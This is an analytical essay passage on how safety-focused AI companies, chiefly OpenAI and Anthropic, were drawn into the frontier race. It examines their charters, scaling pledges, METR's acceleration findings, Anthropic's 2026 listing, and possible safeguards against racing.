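A private attack could also upset deterrence between states. If an American group disabled a Chinese laboratory, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect the American government, which would have a motive and would be expected to deny involvement. They would have to decide how to respond before they knew who was responsible.

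## How the safety group can become the one racing

If a safety-focused group can't persuade its rival to slow down, and no government will restrain the rival, the group can still try to win the race. OpenAI's founders set out to do roughly this in 2015. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with a more complicated plan. Both companies are now among the projects that other safety-focused groups most want to slow.

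### How a group gets drawn in

The safety group starts by judging that a careless rival must not be the first to build AGI. It sees that developers and governments listen most to people who can build frontier models themselves, so it sets out to build one. That takes more chips and engineers than donors will pay for, so the group brings in investors and sells products. Soon many people depend on its growth, because investors want a return, staff own shares, and customers expect a better model every few months. After several releases without a disaster, managers come to see release as the default and want a special reason to delay. Competitors learn from the group's success what is possible and have a new rival to fear, so they speed up. The group takes this as proof that it was right to enter the race.

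This can happen without dishonesty, because each step can look reasonable when the group takes it. But if five steps each have a 90 per cent chance of being right, independently of one another, the chance that all five are right is only 59 per cent. A group with customers and shareholders also has few occasions to go back and check the first step.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman sent Elon Musk an email that appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' emails. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", set up so that the technology would belong to the world. The comparison was more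 apt than Altman probably intended, since the Allied scientists had also set out to beat a rival that turned out not to be building a bomb. Altman's fear had a better basis, because Google had bought DeepMind the year before and DeepMind was trying to build AGI.

Google's spending then helped set OpenAI's budget. Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". In another email he wrote that the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI's own account, reported that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. A single year at the rate Musk described would have cost about fifteen times that total. The founders were budgeting to keep up with Google, which takes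 a very different amount of money from studying safety.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* says that the company and Musk agreed in 2017 that a for-profit structure would come next, and that the talks ended when the other founders refused to give him full control. OpenAI wrote this while defending itself against his lawsuit, so its account of who behaved well deserves some suspicion, but the emails do support the part about the for-profit structure.

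OpenAI's nonprofit foundation now owns a stake in the business and receives more if the business reaches a certain valuation. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents this as an advantage because the foundation will have more to give away if the company succeeds. The foundation's giving begins with a $25 billion commitment that includes work on curing diseases. But the foundation also loses money if OpenAI stops, so the people responsible for the mission have a respectable reason to want growth as well as a selfish one.

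The company's stated purpose changed too. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared OpenAI's tax filings and found that by 2024 the mission statement had been cut to a single sentence with no mention of safety. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI still employs safety researchers and has stopped training runs, and a mission statement on a tax form does little to bind the company.

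Altman seems to recognise the general danger. In an April 2026 blog post, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. Sharing may be the right remedy for concentrated power, but it does not help against racing, because a company that wants everyone to have AI has to keep building and selling it.

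### The promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 charter, which ETO Agora reproduces, OpenAI said it worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

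This is an unusually good promise. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut corners because they would lose something if another team won. A company willing to help a careful winner has much less to lose, and the winner can take more care because it has one fewer competitor. The promise also lets a safety-focused group leave the race without waiting for everyone else to stop.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever acted on its promise to stop competing with a careful project that is close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether the other project was careful enough and whether it was ahead. The second question is very hard when companies are a few months apart, because two of them would reach a better-than-even chance of success within two years at almost the same time, and each could sincerely expect to finish first.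 The promise is easiest to apply to a careful rival with a long lead, and there has been no such rival.

OpenAI's promise may not have been triggered yet, either. Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* reports that Amodei wrote in early 2026 that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but could also be considerably further off. That is a weaker claim than saying Anthropic would more likely than not succeed within two years, so OpenAI has not clearly broken its word.

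It is less clear whether the promise still exists. In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which no longer mentions stepping aside, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026). *Our principles* does not say that OpenAI has repealed the charter, but it does say that the company expects periods when it must work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the 2018 promise, since it could apply to any project and any serious problem, but it has no trigger and does not commit OpenAI to give up first place. Altman also promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change. He could start by saying plainly whether the company would still stop and assist.

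The same statement shows how caution can wear away. Altman recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and calls this "a misplaced worry". He credits the episode with teaching OpenAI to release its systems step by step and learn from how people use them. OpenAI may have learned the right lesson about GPT-2, but a company that has had a series of false alarms will find the next alarm harder to believe, even if the models have changed completely.

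### Anthropic's purpose and its changed pledge

Amodei worked on AI risk from about 2016, and he writes that the lack of easy answers made him question whether to work in the field at all. He decided that the size of the risk depended heavily on how each of the many organisations able to build powerful AI trained, tested and guarded its models. He concluded that a careful company could make the whole industry less risky than it would be without that company. This argument is more defensible than the one in Altman's email because it does not depend on Anthropic finishing first, but it does require Anthropic to influence its competitors' care more than their speed.

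Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was developing. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A Bloomberg Law report, listed by the law firm Cravath (2026), described the change as a caveat added "in race against rivals".

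Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the change. If a company without a lead pauses alone, a competitor that may be less careful develops the dangerous capability just as soon. A promise to pause regardless of what competitors do could make the world slightly worse.

If four evenly matched companies all adopted the new rule, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to pause, however dangerous their models became. Only a clear leader would have to pause, and if it lost its lead by doing so, it could start again. The old pledge was burdensome, but competitors could rely on it without working out who was ahead. Under the new rule, they know that Anthropic's restraint depends on how fast they move.

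Anthropic's present policy also separates what the company plans to do itself from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's admission that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The admission is candid, and a law that bound every company would remove the difficulty. Until there is one, though, Anthropic is recommending measures it thinks the situation requires while reserving the right not to take them. Its six-week delay in November is evidence in its favour, because the company had no obvious lead at the time and the revised pledge does not seem to have required the delay.

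### What METR measured

METR found that Anthropic's development had sped up. In the 11-week study behind that finding, researchers estimated that the company's models had been improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within a year.

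Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. Since overall progress only doubled, either they overestimated the gain or the model sped up work that was not limiting progress. METR also warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

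METR measured only Anthropic's speed, not whether it was cutting precautions to stay ahead, so the finding does not prove that Anthropic is racing. A company whose tools keep improving could hold back considerably and still work twice as fast as before. Other developers also use AI in their research, so Anthropic's competitors may have accelerated as much.

It does show how much restraint the company would need to slow down in any ordinary sense. If Anthropic stopped all development for six weeks and worked at 1.9 times its old rate for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress as it used to make in about 87 weeks. To make only 52 weeks' worth, it would have to stop for nearly 25 weeks. Its actual delay affected only one training run.

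The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Amodei published his essay calling for the frontier to slow down on 12 September, and at least one of those training runs finished around or after that date. He was asking for an industry-wide effort, and a company cannot reasonably abandon every run as soon as he publishes such a call. Still, anyone at a rival who read the essay and later read METR's report could conclude that Anthropic wanted others to slow down first.

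### The listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion and began trading at a value of about $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). It had been worth around $20 billion in 2024. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

Anthropic's spending commitments matter more than its share price. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts its commitments to buy computing at nearly $900 billion, or about 20 years of revenue at the 2026 rate. The listing and an accompanying private share sale raised $107 billion, roughly 12 per cent of that amount. Anthropic has not yet made a profit, and it can meet the rest only if its revenue keeps growing very quickly. A long pause in improving its models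 would therefore threaten its ability to honour contracts it has already signed.

Many of Anthropic's new investors gain both when its shares rise and when it buys more hardware or computing. Those in the private sale included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, which supply the chip industry, and Google and Microsoft, which sell computing. Google's stake may have one good effect, because a competitor that owns part of Anthropic loses less if Anthropic wins, which means lower enmity in the race model.

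Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10 per cent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that they have pledged to give 80 per cent of it to charity. The pledge makes personal greed a less plausible motive. But a 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost those charities about $12 billion, so the founders have a respectable reason to want growth, as OpenAI's foundation does.

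On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models, and not to bend to business or political pressure. He argued that the money made the company stronger and so better able to do the right thing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He has a point, because a company with tens of billions in the bank can survive a pause that would ruin a start-up. The founders had also written to investors that developing AI safely might mean slowing its capabilities, as Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports, so shareholders had fair warning. They also did not seem to mind the delay that came 11 days later. But a six-week delay is a small test, and nobody knows how they would react to one that lasted a year.

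Some safety advocates thought the company had already failed. An open letter that week called the offering a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good", and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, joined a protest outside its headquarters. The letter is harsh, since Anthropic has been more open about risk than a company seeking only power would need to be.

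Hindustan Times reported that the listing's success made it more urgent for OpenAI to move quickly on its own listing. Executives at both companies had already pressed their bankers for news of the other's plans, according to Daily Sabah, and some banks set up internal barriers to stop leaks. So the companies were competing for investors' money as well as competing to build more capable AI, and a company that has just raised money under those conditions has to show investors progress.

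### The race to the top

Amodei's defence is his "Race to the Top", in which competition for staff and customers spreads good practices. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Anthropic also publishes technical safety methods that other companies can adopt, and detailed risk analyses that help the public and governments supervise the whole industry.

He compares the spread of good practices to Adam Smith's invisible hand. It happens through many uncoordinated decisions, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but thinks the race to the top can powerfully counteract it. There is at least some evidence that technical practices spread this way. Amodei says that other companies have adopted aspects of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to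 follow written principles. Models built by careful developers may also be among the best defences against carelessly built AI.

He concedes the main difficulty, which is that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He writes that Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years, has made many mistakes, and has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

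Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running both races at once. He would object less if he thought the race to the top would lead to a safe outcome, but he considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". In his view, if competitors copied them perfectly, the industry would reach superintelligence sooner and still be unprepared. He also doubts the evidence from hiring, because applicants want to look like a good fit for Anthropic and may name a safety practice as their reason for joining when they really came for the work or the pay. In his review of Amodei's essay from early 2026, he complained that Amodei had in effect affirmed his commitment to racing on the ground that others would go ahead regardless, the same argument Altman made about different rivals in his 2015 email.

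Amodei and Zvi are partly answering different questions, since Amodei compares a world with Anthropic to one without it, while Zvi compares a leading Anthropic to one that stays a little behind. The table uses invented numbers and assumes, as in previous examples, that each month of earlier arrival adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

| Anthropic's position | Months by which dangerous AI arrives sooner | Points of risk removed by better practice elsewhere | Net change in risk |
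|---|---|---|---|
| No Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Close second | 2 | 5 | 3 points lower |
| Leader | 6 | 8 | 2 points lower |

With these figures, Amodei is right that Anthropic reduces the risk, and Zvi is right that it should not try to lead. If Anthropic led and brought dangerous AI forward by nine months instead of six, it would raise the risk by a point, and the world would be safer without Anthropic. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, so the dispute will last until somebody measures them.

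### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

If Amodei is right, burdensome practices as well as easy ones should spread from Anthropic to its competitors. Two training pauses in the summer of 2026 are only weak evidence of this. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic then revealed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported. OpenAI announced its pause first, and both companies had just had trouble with their own agents, which could explain both pauses without imitation. It would be stronger evidence if one company paused without a recent incident, and a competitor then paused for the same length of time and gave the first company's example as its reason.

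Competitors' internal plans would reveal more than their public statements. If a company brought a launch forward because of a new Claude model, that would support Zvi. If it hired more safety staff because candidates kept choosing Anthropic, that would support Amodei. Companies rarely publish such records, but Musk's dispute with OpenAI has already made public some emails about how OpenAI's founders saw Google.

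Anthropic could supply some of the evidence by publishing a dated list of the practices that the thousands of candidates it has recruited gave as reasons for joining. Outsiders could then check whether competitors adopted those practices sooner than ones no recruit had mentioned. Someone independent should ask the recruits, preferably after they have started work, when they no longer need to impress anyone.

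How Anthropic acts when it falls behind would also be revealing. Moran reported that on the day of the listing, Amodei said the goal was to improve the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time". If he means this, Anthropic should be able to spend a year in second place without loosening its safety rules or rushing out a model. The February change to the pledge is a bad sign, because it weakens the company's commitment to pause when it has no lead.

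### Safeguards against racing

A group can write down in advance what would make it stop. It is best to do this early, when the group would lose little by stopping and the people writing the rule do not know which model it will apply to. Written conditions also make later changes visible. For example, anyone can compare OpenAI's charter with its newer principles. But written conditions do not show that the group will obey them. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research during 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). A revision may be an improvement, but a company that can amend a rule whenever the rule is about to apply has not given up much freedom.

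The threshold that Anthropic now uses shows how hard these conditions are to write. A company meets it if AI speeds up progress so much that one year brings what would otherwise have taken two, and if the trend seems likely to go further. On 10 November Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner explains that acting on expectations is sensible because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. In a filing eight days earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. If a company moving at double speed notices three months late, it has already made progress that would have taken six months at the old rate.

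Anthropic did not have to stop when it met the threshold. Its policy calls for closer monitoring of staff and AI systems, more research on security, and tests of whether its models are aligned. These precautions are useful, but a stopping condition has to name something the company will stop doing. It would also help if an outsider had to agree with the company on whether it had met the condition, and if amendments took effect only after a year, too late to excuse the model that prompted them.

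Outside evaluators can show whether a company is telling the truth about itself. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report for August understated how fast its progress was accelerating. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. If the models had, Anthropic took almost four months to declare it.

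Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check but thought that publishing a "roadmap" would increase the danger. He may well be right, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's business. One solution is to let a second evaluator or a government agency see the full report and say publicly whether it agrees. METR takes no payment from the companies, but it depends on them for access. Its work can show that a company is racing, but it had no power to make Anthropic slow down.

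The group should also be required to re-examine the threat that brought it into the race. OpenAI's founders were afraid of Google. By 2026 Altman was writing about a small handful of companies that might control superintelligence, while Amodei's reasons for continuing included authoritarian states. These dangers may all be real, but if the rival keeps changing and the group always concludes that it should keep racing, it should suspect that the rival is no longer the reason. At fixed dates, people with no shares in the company could ask how far ahead the rival would be if the group stopped, and whether the rival is still less careful. They should write down beforehand which answers would end the race. The scientists at Los Alamos had no such review. A review shows whether the group's reason still holds but not how to leave the race, which is why a promise like the one in OpenAI's charter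 is valuable.

Finally, the group can ask whether it would accept the same restraint on itself. If it wants a regulator to stop a rival at a certain threshold, it should be willing to stop there too, even when it is ahead. Amodei's proposed law would bind Anthropic, which partly answers the charge that the company is seeking rules to protect its position. As a harder test, Anthropic could say whether it would stop competing with OpenAI and help it if OpenAI were more careful and closer to AGI, and who would decide whether it was. If each company trusts only its own judgement of who is careful, both will keep going. Accepting the restraint is good evidence that a group is sincere, but a sincere group can still speed everyone up, as some of the people who set out to keep AI out of Google's hands probably did.
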